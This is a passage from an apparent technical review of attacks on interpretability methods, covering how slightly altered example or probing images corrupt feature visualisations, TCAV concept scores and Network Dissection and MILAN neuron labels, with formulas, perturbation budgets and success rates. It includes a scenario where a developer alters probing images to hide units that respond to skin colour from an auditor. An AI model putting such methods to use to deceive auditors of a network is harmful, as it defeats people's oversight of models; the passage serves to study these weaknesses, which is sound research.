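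$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

The full version also accounts for how the features vary together. The table gives the results.

| | No facet | Clean run 1 | Clean run 2 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run 1 | 1.08 | | | |
| Clean run 2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | | |
| Noise | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.14 | |
| Attack | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.36 |

The two clean runs differ by 0.26, so replacing one set of striped photographs with another changes the pictures relatively little. The pictures from the attacked examples differ from the clean runs by 1.39 and 1.34, about five times as much. This ratio exaggerates the contrast somewhat because the formula adds up squared differences. Taking square roots reduces it to about 2.3.

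Omitting the facet term changes the pictures by 1.08 and 0.96 compared with the clean runs, which is less than the attack changes them. If the attack had only cancelled the steering towards stripes, the attacked pictures should have been close to those made without the facet term, but they differ from these by 0.94. The facet term therefore still had a substantial effect after the attack, but it steered the pictures towards something other than stripes. This fits the geometric example, in which the leftover direction rewards something unrelated to the original concept.

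Brown and Kvinge also show pictures of a single channel in a later layer, mixed4d, with a striped facet and a dotted one. The clean pictures have visible stripes and dots, but after the attack neither picture seems related to its concept. This is their own judgement of one channel, and they did not ask anyone else to rate the pictures. Having people predict a unit's activations, as Borowski and colleagues did, but from clean and altered facets, would show whether the attack misleads people about the unit or only produces a picture they would discard as unreadable.

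The distance can't settle this either, because it compares whole sets of pictures, not the two pictures of each channel. If an attack had swapped the pictures of two channels, the distance would be zero, although both channels would have the wrong picture. Brown and Kvinge also had fewer images than the standard version of the distance needs, so they took the features from the second block of InceptionV3 instead of from near its end. Their values are therefore not comparable with Fréchet Inception Distances from other work. Features from such an early stage should change when stripes become speckle, but they may also change with a colour shift that a person would ignore.

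The visualisation results are averaged across layers, including mixed3a, which comes before mixed3b in InceptionV1. The attacker computed the image changes for mixed3b, but a concept direction fitted there cannot steer a channel in mixed3a, because the network computes that channel first. For the mixed3a channels, at least, the direction presumably came from a layer before mixed3b, which would mean that changes aimed at one layer also disrupted another. Brown and Kvinge found this kind of carry-over in their TCAV experiments, but they don't report visualisation results for each layer separately.

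### Why plain noise does almost as much

The pictures made with noisy examples differ from the two clean runs by 1.21 and 1.14, on average 86% of the difference that the attack produced. The noisy and attacked pictures differ from each other by 0.36, not much more than the two clean runs differ from each other. By this measure, random noise and a calculated attack changed the pictures by nearly the same amount and in a similar way.

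This is surprising, because random noise is usually much less effective than an adversarial perturbation. Brown and Kvinge conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even when nobody attacks them, but they do not pursue the comparison further.

How to interpret this result depends on the strength of the noise, which the paper does not give. If the noise was about as strong as the attack's changes, then the optimisation added little, and almost any disturbance of the examples would have worked. If the noise was much stronger, the attack still has the advantage of achieving the same effect with changes that are harder to see. Runs with increasing amounts of noise would show which is the case.

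There is also a likely reason why noise would have such a large effect here. Brown and Kvinge added it to the striped examples and not to the contrast images, so the two sets differed in graininess as well as in stripes, and the direction could reflect both. With the difference-of-means method, the effect is easy to calculate. If noise shifts the activations of the concept examples by $\bar{\Delta}$ on average, the new direction is

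$$v' = v + \bar{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the dots channel also responds to grain, so noise raises it by 3 and leaves the stripes channel unchanged. The direction turns 37 degrees, from $(4, 0)$ to $(4, 3)$. Its stripes component is still 4, but for the unit in the table, the gain from adding dots rises from 2 to 8 while the gain from adding stripes stays at 5, so the optimiser would now favour dots over stripes.

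This could also explain an apparent conflict with later work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept directions are highly robust to Gaussian noise. In that test, however, the direction stays fixed and the noise affects only the images that it scores. In the two-channel example, the clean direction $(4, 0)$ would pass such a test perfectly, because the noise moves an image's activations by $(0, 3)$ and

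$$(4, 0) \cdot (0, 3) = 0.$$

The direction turns by 37 degrees when the concept examples used to fit it contain the same noise. A direction can therefore be unstable when users derive it from noisy images, even if it is very stable when they apply it to such images.

It also fits Brown and Kvinge's TCAV results, where noise reduced the importance of stripes for zebras much less than the attack did. A TCAV score measures the network's response to real images along the concept direction, so a new component in that direction affects the score only if the class depends on it. In feature visualisation, the optimiser can add as much of the new component as the unit responds to, so a component that barely affects the TCAV score can still dominate the visualisation.

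The attack leaves a similar trace because it also adds fine-grained changes to every concept example and to none of the contrast images. The objective should suppress this trace in mixed3b, since it penalises any remaining difference from $\mu_U$. But 20 steps within a small budget are unlikely to remove the trace completely, and nothing suppresses it in the other layers. If both directions partly represent graininess, that would explain why the noisy and attacked pictures are so alike.

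This is uncertain because noise may also weaken the network's response to the stripes themselves. Adding equally strong noise to the contrast images would help separate the two explanations. Most of the damage should then disappear if the classifier had mainly learned to detect grain, but remain if the noise had mainly obscured the stripes. Brown and Kvinge did not include this control.

In both cases, the problem could arise by accident. Brown and Kvinge suggest that natural differences between the concept examples and the network's training images might have similar effects. For example, a user might take striped pictures from heavily compressed web pages and contrast images from a cleaner collection. The classifier could then learn to detect compression along with stripes, and the visualisation could show both. But Brown and Kvinge tested only artificial noise, so the size of the effect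 for ordinary differences in image quality is unknown.

### Gaps in the evidence

All the measurements of visualisations come from one network and one facet, stripes. Stripes are a texture, and textures may be unusually easy to disrupt because a change to fine detail can interfere with them directly. A face or a building has a larger structure that might survive better in the network's activations. The facets that Goh and colleagues found most useful in CLIP, such as faces and text, also have this larger structure, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on them.

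Brown and Kvinge also measured only one clean facet, stripes. The distance between ordinary striped and ordinary dotted pictures would have been a useful comparison. If it were about 1.4, the attack would change the pictures as much as switching to another concept does. If it were much larger, the attack would look less drastic than the comparison with the clean runs suggests. They also used a single perturbation budget, so we don't know how small the changes could be before the effect becomes indistinguishable from the normal variation between runs.

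The targeted attack has not been tested on visualisations. The example in the paper's title, in which pictures of corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs, is a TCAV result. The geometry suggests that a targeted attack could also make a striped facet look dotted. This would be more dangerous than an untargeted attack, because users would have no reason to suspect a clear picture of the wrong thing. But the attacker would have to move the examples close to a specific concept, not just away from their original one, and a pixel change of 8/255 may not be enough for every pair of concepts.

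As of December 2026, no replication of the visualisation experiment appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), used the targeted attack on the same network to make dots appear more important for recognising zebras. The result supports the claim that altered examples can redirect a concept direction, but the study measured only TCAV scores. Other research on misleading explanations changes something other than the example images. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) retrains the network, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) alters the text that a language model receives.

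## Does altering the examples mislead other methods and other networks?

Altered examples also mislead TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), even in networks that the attacker never used. TCAV produces a score instead of a picture. Kim and colleagues designed it to answer questions such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. It relies on the same kind of concept direction as faceted feature visualisation, so it shares the weakness. Even without tampering, its scores can change a good deal because users choose different examples, contrast images and layers.

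### How TCAV scores a concept

Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ for the image $x$, let $h_k$ be the part of the network that turns these into a score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the concept direction. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for that one image, is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move slightly along $v$. If it is positive, a little more of the concept raises the class score.

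To get one number for a whole class, Kim and colleagues take a set $X_k$ of images of that class and count how many have a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means the concept favours the class, a score near 0 means it counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Brown and Kvinge instead average the sensitivities and call the result the magnitude score. For three zebra photographs with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the fraction is 2/3 and the magnitude score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

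The fraction does not measure strength, so a concept that barely affects any zebra photograph can still score 1 if its effect is always positive. The magnitude score includes strength, but it has no fixed range, its neutral value is 0, and it grows with the length of $v$.

Kim and colleagues use a t-test to rule out meaningless directions, checking whether the average score over many fits differs from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots scored highly for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. Brown and Kvinge compare the concept's scores with the scores of random images. Neither test is designed to catch altered examples, which affect every fit alike.

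The example with one channel for stripes and one for dots shows what the attack does to the score. Suppose that the zebra score rises with stripes and falls slightly with dots, so that its gradient is $(2, -0.5)$. The clean direction $(4, 0)$ gives a sensitivity of 8. The direction from the altered examples, $(0.1, 0.4)$, gives

$$2 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.$$

Stripes now appear irrelevant to zebras, although neither the network nor the zebra photographs have changed.

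### Stripes and zebras under attack

Brown and Kvinge took their striped images from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection of texture photographs. They fitted each direction 70 times, each time against a different set of random ImageNet images. The attack pushes the examples towards the average of the activations of another 1,000 random images. They computed a separate attack for each of six layers of InceptionV1, from mixed3a to mixed4d, and another for the network's final class scores (its logits). The table gives the magnitude scores of stripes for the zebra class in four layers.

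| Striped examples | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Range over attacks aimed at six layers | 0.17–0.29 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.33 | 0.18–0.44 |
| Attack aimed at the final class scores | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Every attack lowered every score by at least a third. The attacker does not need to know which layer the user will examine, since attacks aimed at other layers worked just as well, and mostly better. In each of the four layers, the attack aimed at that layer was one of the two least effective of the six. Some of the differences are within the margins of error, which reach 0.11, but a random ordering would produce this pattern only about once in 81 cases.

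A possible reason is that an attack suppresses the trace of its pixel changes only in the layer it targets. In other layers, this trace may turn the direction further away from stripes.

The scores remain above 0, so by the definition of the magnitude score, stripes still count slightly towards zebra. The zebra results do not show whether a user would dismiss stripes, because that depends on how random images score in the same layers, and those scores are not included. The fall in the scores may also overstate how far the direction turned. If the attack made the direction a tenth as long without turning it, the magnitude score would drop by 90% while the fraction of positive sensitivities stayed the same. Kim and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length at 1, but Brown and Kvinge do not mention doing so.

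The attack also reduced the importance of scales for several classes of snake. The effect varied by layer. For green snakes, the score was only slightly lower in mixed3b but much lower in mixed4a.

Stripes and scales are both textures, but Brown and Kvinge also tested concepts that included shapes. They used a different network, a ResNet-18 trained to tell bird species apart, and defined concepts by attributes such as a needle-shaped or spatulate bill. For Brewer's blackbird, the attack significantly changed the scores of the three concepts they plotted. They paired every attribute with 70 species, whether or not it described the bird, so these tests show that scores for shapes can change, but not that an important shape can be made to look unimportant.

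### Noise and the claim of brittleness

Brown and Kvinge's claim that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker seems fair for the visualisations, but the evidence for TCAV is much weaker. Noise lowered the TCAV score sharply in mixed3b, from 0.90 to 0.62, and slightly in mixed3a. In the other two layers the score fell by 0.02 and 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

Even the sharp fall would probably not mislead a user, because it brings mixed3b down to the level of the other layers, and the user would still conclude that stripes matter for zebras in all four. On average over the four layers, noise lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.64, while the attacks aimed at particular layers lowered it to 0.30. The calculated pattern therefore matters much more for TCAV than for the visualisations, although the comparison is approximate because the strength of the noise is unknown.

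### Making corgis important for honeycombs

For the targeted version of the attack, Brown and Kvinge chose three concepts that should have little to do with honeycombs: corgis, dumbbells and a bubbly texture. They altered the examples of each to move their activations towards the average for honeycombed textures. This raised all three concepts' scores for the honeycomb class in all six layers tested. A user would conclude that the network looks for corgis when it identifies a honeycomb, and might withdraw a model that works well.

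He and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with dots and zebras, and their results are easier to interpret because they used the fraction of positive sensitivities. They pushed dotted images towards striped ones in mixed5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet. The score for dots in that layer rose from 0.52, almost exactly neutral, to 0.96. Averaged over all the layers they examined, it rose from 0.46 to 0.75. Clean striped examples averaged 0.78, so the altered dots looked nearly as important for zebras as real stripes.

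An untargeted attack can also reverse a ranking of concepts. Kim and colleagues proposed a relative score for comparing similar concepts, which uses images of competing concepts instead of random contrast images. With clean examples, Brown and Kvinge found that stripes mattered more for zebras than dots or zigzags did. After they altered the striped examples, dots came far ahead of stripes in all three layers they tested. Zigzags also overtook stripes, clearly in one layer and slightly in the other two. Because a relative score measures each concept against the others, weakening one can make another look important even though the attacker never altered the second concept's images.

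### Transfer to other networks

An attacker often has no copy of the network the user is studying. Brown and Kvinge therefore altered striped images with InceptionV1 and used them to fit directions in two other networks trained on ImageNet, MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer. They tested the three MobileNetV2 layers that had responded to stripes beforehand, and blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the transformer. The zebra scores fell significantly everywhere except in block 4 of the transformer.

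The transformer is the more surprising case because it processes images very differently from InceptionV1. But all three networks learned from the same photographs, so they may rely on similar fine detail. An attack might transfer less well between networks trained on different data, such as photographs and medical scans.

Brown and Kvinge do not report a noise test for these two networks, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the calculated pattern and how much would come from any disturbance of the images. The test also covers only one pair, stripes and zebras. They describe the transfer between architectures as moderate.

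### Altering the classified images instead

The original TCAV paper also contains an adversarial test, but one that used unaltered concept examples. Kim and colleagues instead altered two kinds of image, random noise and photographs of other things, until the network classified them as zebras. The TCAV scores for these images showed a different pattern across concepts from the scores for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggested that users could record the usual scores for each class and treat a departure from them as a warning of a possible attack.

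The sensitivity, $\nabla h_k(f_\ell(x)) \cdot v$, depends on both the image $x$ and the concept direction $v$. Kim and colleagues changed only $x$, and the resulting change in their scores was useful information because the network really had arrived at "zebra" in an unusual way. Brown and Kvinge altered the concept examples, which changed $v$ but not the network or the zebra photographs, so any change in the score was an error. The proposed warning system depends on sound directions. If someone altered the concept examples before a user recorded the usual scores, they could corrupt the standard the user applies to later images.

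*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also altered the classified images and reported similar changes. When attacks made a network mistake photographs of fire engines for taxis, the concept for the lower part of the cab fell from first to third in importance. Its weight changed from −7.6 to about −25 under one attack and −27 under another.

Schnoor and colleagues went to a greater extreme and chose the direction itself, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of three classes, they decided whether the sensitivities should be mostly positive or mostly negative, then searched for a direction that gave this result. They present this as a worst case. It proves that a harmful direction exists, but not that anyone could produce it by slightly altering photographs.

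### Different examples of the same concept

Users who pick different photographs for the same concept can get very different directions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted directions for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, two labelled collections of photographs. The cosine similarity between the two directions for each concept averaged only about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

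Poor classifiers do not explain this, because for the average concept, the direction ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what the two collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

The angle is larger than the 76 degrees in the two-channel example of an attack, but the practical effect may be smaller. Suppose that two users obtain the directions $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular. For a class with the gradient $(2, 0, 0)$, both directions give a sensitivity of 2, and the users agree. For a class with the gradient $(0, 1, 0)$, the first direction gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the users disagree. The angle between two directions therefore isn't enough to predict whether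 users will agree about a particular class.

*Probing the Probes* identifies spurious correlations as the main reason directions fail to match the intended concept. If most photographs of dogs also show grass, a classifier can learn to detect grass instead of dogs and still look accurate on test images with the same bias.

Some flaws in the examples do little harm. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which extends TCAV with maps of where a concept appears, tested what happens when unrelated images get mixed in with the examples. Adding a few to the striped images for zebras, or to the steeple images for churches, did not change the results significantly. Simple algebra suggests why. Let $\mu_C$ be the average activations of the concept examples and $\mu_R$ those of random images, which also serve as the contrast set. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are really random images, the difference between the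 averages becomes

$$(1-p)\,\mu_C + p\,\mu_R - \mu_R = (1-p)(\mu_C - \mu_R).$$

The direction vector gets shorter but still points the same way. A few stray images therefore matter much less than a flaw in every image, such as grass behind every dog or a calculated change to every photograph.

### Different random images and different layers

Two users with the same concept examples can get different TCAV scores because they compare those examples with different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random images made the concept direction more stable in all the networks they tried, including a Vision Transformer, but in most settings the score still varied about as much as before.

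The reason is that the standard score counts only signs. Suppose that every zebra photograph has the same gradient, $g$, and that the concept is truly neutral, so $g \cdot v = 0$. The fitted direction always contains a small error, $e$, and the sensitivity of every photograph is then

$$g \cdot (v + e) = g \cdot e.$$

If this is 0.001, the score is 1, but if it is −0.001, the score is 0. Using more random images makes the error smaller, but its sign is still random. Real photographs have different gradients, so the jumps are usually smaller. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instability is worst for borderline concepts, where users most need a reliable answer. Brown and Kvinge's magnitude score avoids this problem because a tiny sensitivity adds only a tiny amount to the average.

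The choice of layer also matters. With unaltered examples, He and colleagues found that zigzags scored slightly higher than stripes for zebras in MobileNetV2, averaging 0.62 and 0.60 over the layers. In one GoogLeNet layer, stripes, dots and zigzags all scored highly for zebras, so a user who examined only that layer would have concluded that all three were important.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, proved that directions in two layers can have exactly the same effect on a network only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. This is partly because the same step along a direction can have different effects on different images. In a layer that replaces negative totals with zero, raising a total from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the output, but raising it from −3 to −2 adds nothing, so no single direction in the next layer can match both effects.

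To see how often this affects conclusions, they tested 16 concepts and 6 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In only 2.1% of cases, the layers split evenly on whether the concept favoured the class. In 14%, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. Layers therefore conflict in a minority of cases, but often enough that a score from a single layer is weak evidence.

### Entangled concepts and a case from medicine

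A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. Nicolson and colleagues generated simple images of coloured, textured shapes, so they knew what defined each class. In one version, only triangles were ever red, though triangles could also be other colours. They trained a network on these images and tested what mattered for the class "striped triangles". Red scored highly, along with stripes and triangles. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not depend on red. Red scored highly because its direction was entangled with the direction for triangles.

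Where a concept appears in the examples can have a similar effect. For the class "striped triangles on the left", examples with stripes on the left gave a high score, while those with stripes on the right often gave a score no different from chance. The network was sensitive to stripes only on the left, so a user whose examples showed them elsewhere could have missed this sensitivity.

Nicolson and colleagues then applied TCAV to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks or blood vessels. When the contrast images were random skin images, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Using images in which doctors had marked the sign as absent raised their accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

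Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of contrast images gave meaningful scores for the medical signs. The directions for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other direction. They think this happened because the two signs shared the same contrast images. The scores were still consistent across layers for many of the signs, and the irregular signs favoured a diagnosis of cancer, as a doctor would expect.

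## Are neuron labels drawn from example images more stable?

A neuron label is a word or phrase, such as "bus", that describes what a neuron responds to. Altered images can change these labels, even though each label depends on tens of thousands of probing images rather than the 40 examples behind one of Brown and Kvinge's concept directions. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) tested two labelling methods, Network Dissection and MILAN. Weak random noise changed a minority of the labels, while small calculated changes to fewer than a tenth of the images could change nearly any label in the deeper layers.

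### How Network Dissection and MILAN name a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a probing dataset called Broden for *Network Dissection*. Its labels cover more than a thousand concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so the dataset records, for example, where the bus is in a street photograph.

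The method runs every image through the network and finds, for each unit, the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. Let $M(x)$ be the marked pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ the pixels that carry the label for concept $c$. The overlap score, known as intersection over union, is

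$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A concept's score is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with that concept, divided by the number that are at least one of the two. The unit takes the name of the highest-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit can be named "bus" even if 95% of the pixels in the second count are active without showing a bus, or show a bus without being active.

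MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, keep only the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked. They pass these to a captioning model that learned from about 60,000 human descriptions of such sets. If $E$ is the set of 15 images, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

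$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

The first term is large if a person would be likely to describe these regions as $d$. The second penalises descriptions that people use for many different units, so that "objects" is not always chosen. The constant $\lambda$, which Hernandez and colleagues set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. They call the results partial and potentially noisy. For example, MILAN's description of a unit that responded to dogs' faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

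### How a few images can flip a label

Both methods report only the highest-scoring label, so the label can change completely when two candidates have close scores. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 images and, for simplicity, Network Dissection counts whole images instead of pixels. Under the 0.5% rule, a unit is then always active on exactly ten images. Ten images in the dataset show a bus and eight show a lorry. At first, the unit is active on six bus images and four lorry images. Someone then alters two of those bus images so that the unit responds to them less. The two images drop out of the top ten, and two more lorry images replace them.

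| | Score for "bus" | Score for "lorry" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6/(10 + 10 − 6) = 0.43 | 4/(10 + 8 − 4) = 0.29 | bus |
| After | 4/(10 + 10 − 4) = 0.25 | 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.50 | lorry |

Altering 0.1% of the images changed the label. The fixed number of active images magnifies the effect, because an image of something else replaces each bus image that drops out. The wrong label also scores higher than the right one did, so a user who treats the score as a measure of confidence would trust the wrong label more.

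Chance can flip a label too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score from a limited dataset can stray from its true value. For overlap scores, the error exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. Here $n$ counts only the images on which the unit is active or the concept appears. Broden has 63,296 images, so for a unit that is active on 0.5% of them and a rare concept, $n$ is about 350. To be 95% sure of the winner among 1,000 candidate concepts, one has to divide the allowed 5% by 1,000, which gives a possible error of 0.12 for each score. The best concept would need a lead of twice that, about 0.25. The bound is cautious, and the real method counts pixels, so in practice a smaller lead may be enough. But a winning score in Network Dissection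 can be 0.15 or lower, and no lead can be larger than the winning score.

Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly. They made 100 new versions of a probing dataset by drawing images from it at random, with repeats, and relabelled units of a ResNet-50 with each version. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units with concepts and tends to give abstract labels such as "bibliographic". Network Dissection may be more stable because it also uses the location of each concept in the image.

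Yan and colleagues then replace the single label with a set, adding the most frequent labels until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. A long set means that the single label only narrowly beat the alternatives. The set would not reliably reveal tampering, because each new version contains about the same share of altered images as the original.

### Random noise

Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the probing images and labelled the units of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. The table gives the share of labels that changed in VGG16's last convolutional layer when every image was noisy. The standard deviation of the noise is for pixel values between 0 and 1.

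| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.8% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| MILAN | 18% | 29% | 36% | 38% | 42% |

A standard deviation of 0.02 is about five brightness levels out of 255, and even at 0.05 the images look unchanged. Adding noise at 0.05 to only a fifth of the images still changed 4% of Network Dissection's labels and 16% of MILAN's. Labels in earlier layers were more stable. In the third of VGG16's five blocks of layers, the strongest Gaussian noise changed fewer than 1% of Network Dissection's labels.

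MILAN is probably more sensitive than Network Dissection because it uses only the 15 top-ranked images. Noise that reorders the top of the ranking may replace several of them at once, whereas Network Dissection combines all the active regions in the dataset. MILAN can also describe the same idea in many ways, so Srivastava and colleagues had to decide when a new description counted as a change.

To decide whether a description had changed, the researchers used the F1-BERT score, which compares two phrases using a language model and equals 1 when they are identical. They judged 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and set the threshold at 0.642, where the number of false alarms equalled the number of missed changes. Individual results can be odd. For example, "doors" and "wall" count as the same (0.86), while "plants" and "green grass" count as different (0.49).

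The two kinds of error cancel out only when real changes are about as common as they were among the 500 pairs. Suppose that half of those pairs had really changed and that the score misjudged 10% of each half. In a new batch where only 10% had really changed, it would report

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%.$$

MILAN's figures for weak noise may therefore be too high, although descriptions that stay the same word for word are always scored correctly. For Network Dissection, any new label counted as a change, even one with a similar meaning. The gap between the two methods is large enough that MILAN is very likely less stable, but the exact size of the gap means little.

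### Calculated changes

Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a network for units that respond to particular skin colours, using probing images supplied by the network's developer. A developer who wanted to hide such units could alter the images so that the units get harmless labels.

Let $A_c(x)$ be the unit's average activation over the pixels of image $x$ that show concept $c$. To move a unit's label from $c$ to a target $t$, the attacker looks for the change

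$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[A_c(x+\delta) - A_t(x+\delta)\big].$$

This weakens the unit's response to buses, for example, and strengthens its response to beds. The attack is specific to the unit, unlike the token pushing attack. In the untargeted version, the attacker picks $t$ at random and counts any new label as a success. Even then, the attack works better when it strengthens another concept as well as suppressing the original, as in the example with buses and lorries. When Srivastava and colleagues only suppressed the original concept, their success rate in VGG16's last convolutional layer at 6/255 fell from 96% to 54%.

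The table shows how often the attack changed Network Dissection's label when it altered fewer than 10% of the images. The table lists each network's layers from early to late.

| Network and layer | Any new label, 2/255 | Any new label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, conv1_2 | 48% | 52% | 5% | 5% |
| VGG16, conv3_3 | 35% | 58% | 14% | 26% |
| VGG16, conv4_3 | 57% | 96% | 30% | 47% |
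| VGG16, conv5_3 | 71% | 96% | 49% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, layer 1 | 16% | 76% | 21% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 29% | 85% | 20% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 75% | 99% | 28% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 | 79% | 99% | 23% | 32% |

At a budget of 4/255, half of what Brown and Kvinge used, the attack changed over 95% of the labels in the last two layers tested in each network. Changing a label to one the attacker chose was much harder than just hiding what a unit detects, and at this budget it worked for at most about half of the units.

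In one successful case, a VGG16 unit had the label "bus" with an overlap score of 0.15. Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images. At 2/255 the score for "bus" fell to 0.10, and at 3/255 the label became "bed", with a score of 0.17. As in the example, the false label scored higher than the true one had. When they altered 800 of 36,500 images, MILAN's description of the same unit changed from "buses" to "beds".

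Other MILAN descriptions changed just as drastically under the untargeted attack, for example from "birds" to "human faces". For VGG16's last convolutional layer, the average similarity between old and new descriptions fell to 0.46 at an attack strength of 4/255, compared with 0.74 under the strongest Gaussian noise. Attacks aimed at a specific new description succeeded for at most 40% of VGG16's units. Altering more images did not always make the attack more effective, because beyond a certain number the changes also affected unrelated concepts.

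Unlike Brown and Kvinge, Srivastava and colleagues give the strength of their noise, so we can compare its effect with that of the calculated changes. The most damaging random noise they tried was Bernoulli noise, in which each change takes one of two values. It changed 13% of Network Dissection's labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer at a level of 0.02 and 22% at 0.03, which lie on either side of 6/255. The calculated attack changed 96% of the labels while altering far fewer images.

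The attacker computes the changes for one unit at a time, so these percentages don't show that one altered dataset relabels a whole layer. Srivastava and colleagues don't report what happens to the other units' labels. Hiding several units at once would require changes that work together, which may be harder. The samples also seem small, since a rate of 96.08% matches 49 units out of 51 and the layer has 512.

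The attacker needs the network but not Broden's pixel labels, because the regions where the unit was originally active can stand in for the concept. This substitution lowered the attack's success rate in the last convolutional layer to 46% at 6/255. Using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations helped only moderately, reducing success in layer 3 at 4/255 from 99% to 76%. The altered images barely affect the network's accuracy, so checking accuracy is a poor way to detect the attack.

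### Why objects and scenes flip more easily than colours and textures

In VGG16, the untargeted attack changed every object, part, scene and material label it was tested on, but failed on some colour and texture labels. The colour failures are probably due in part to the number of images with each label. In Broden, the average colour label appears in 59,250 images, compared with 491 for an object label and 38 for a scene label. An attacker who may alter up to 10% of the dataset, or about 6,300 images, can therefore alter every image with an average object or scene label, but only about a tenth of those with an average colour label.

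This cannot explain the textures, which average just 140 images per label. Depth is a more likely reason. Bau and colleagues found that colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, while object and part detectors become more common in the later ones. A position in VGG16's second convolutional layer depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 colour values, while one in the last convolutional layer depends on 196 by 196 pixels, or about 115,000 values. Small changes to these values can therefore add up to much more in the later layer.

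Srivastava and colleagues did not compare categories within a single layer, so a texture unit deep in the network might flip as easily as an object unit. Still, their results don't support the idea that textures are unusually easy to disrupt. That idea is one possible explanation for the strong effect on Brown and Kvinge's striped facet, but the two attacks differ too much to settle the question.

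### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The same neuron can appear to mean different things in different probing datasets, even when the data is unaltered. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and mostly began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

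To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four text collections with a total of 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating for a neuron or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Someone who used only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

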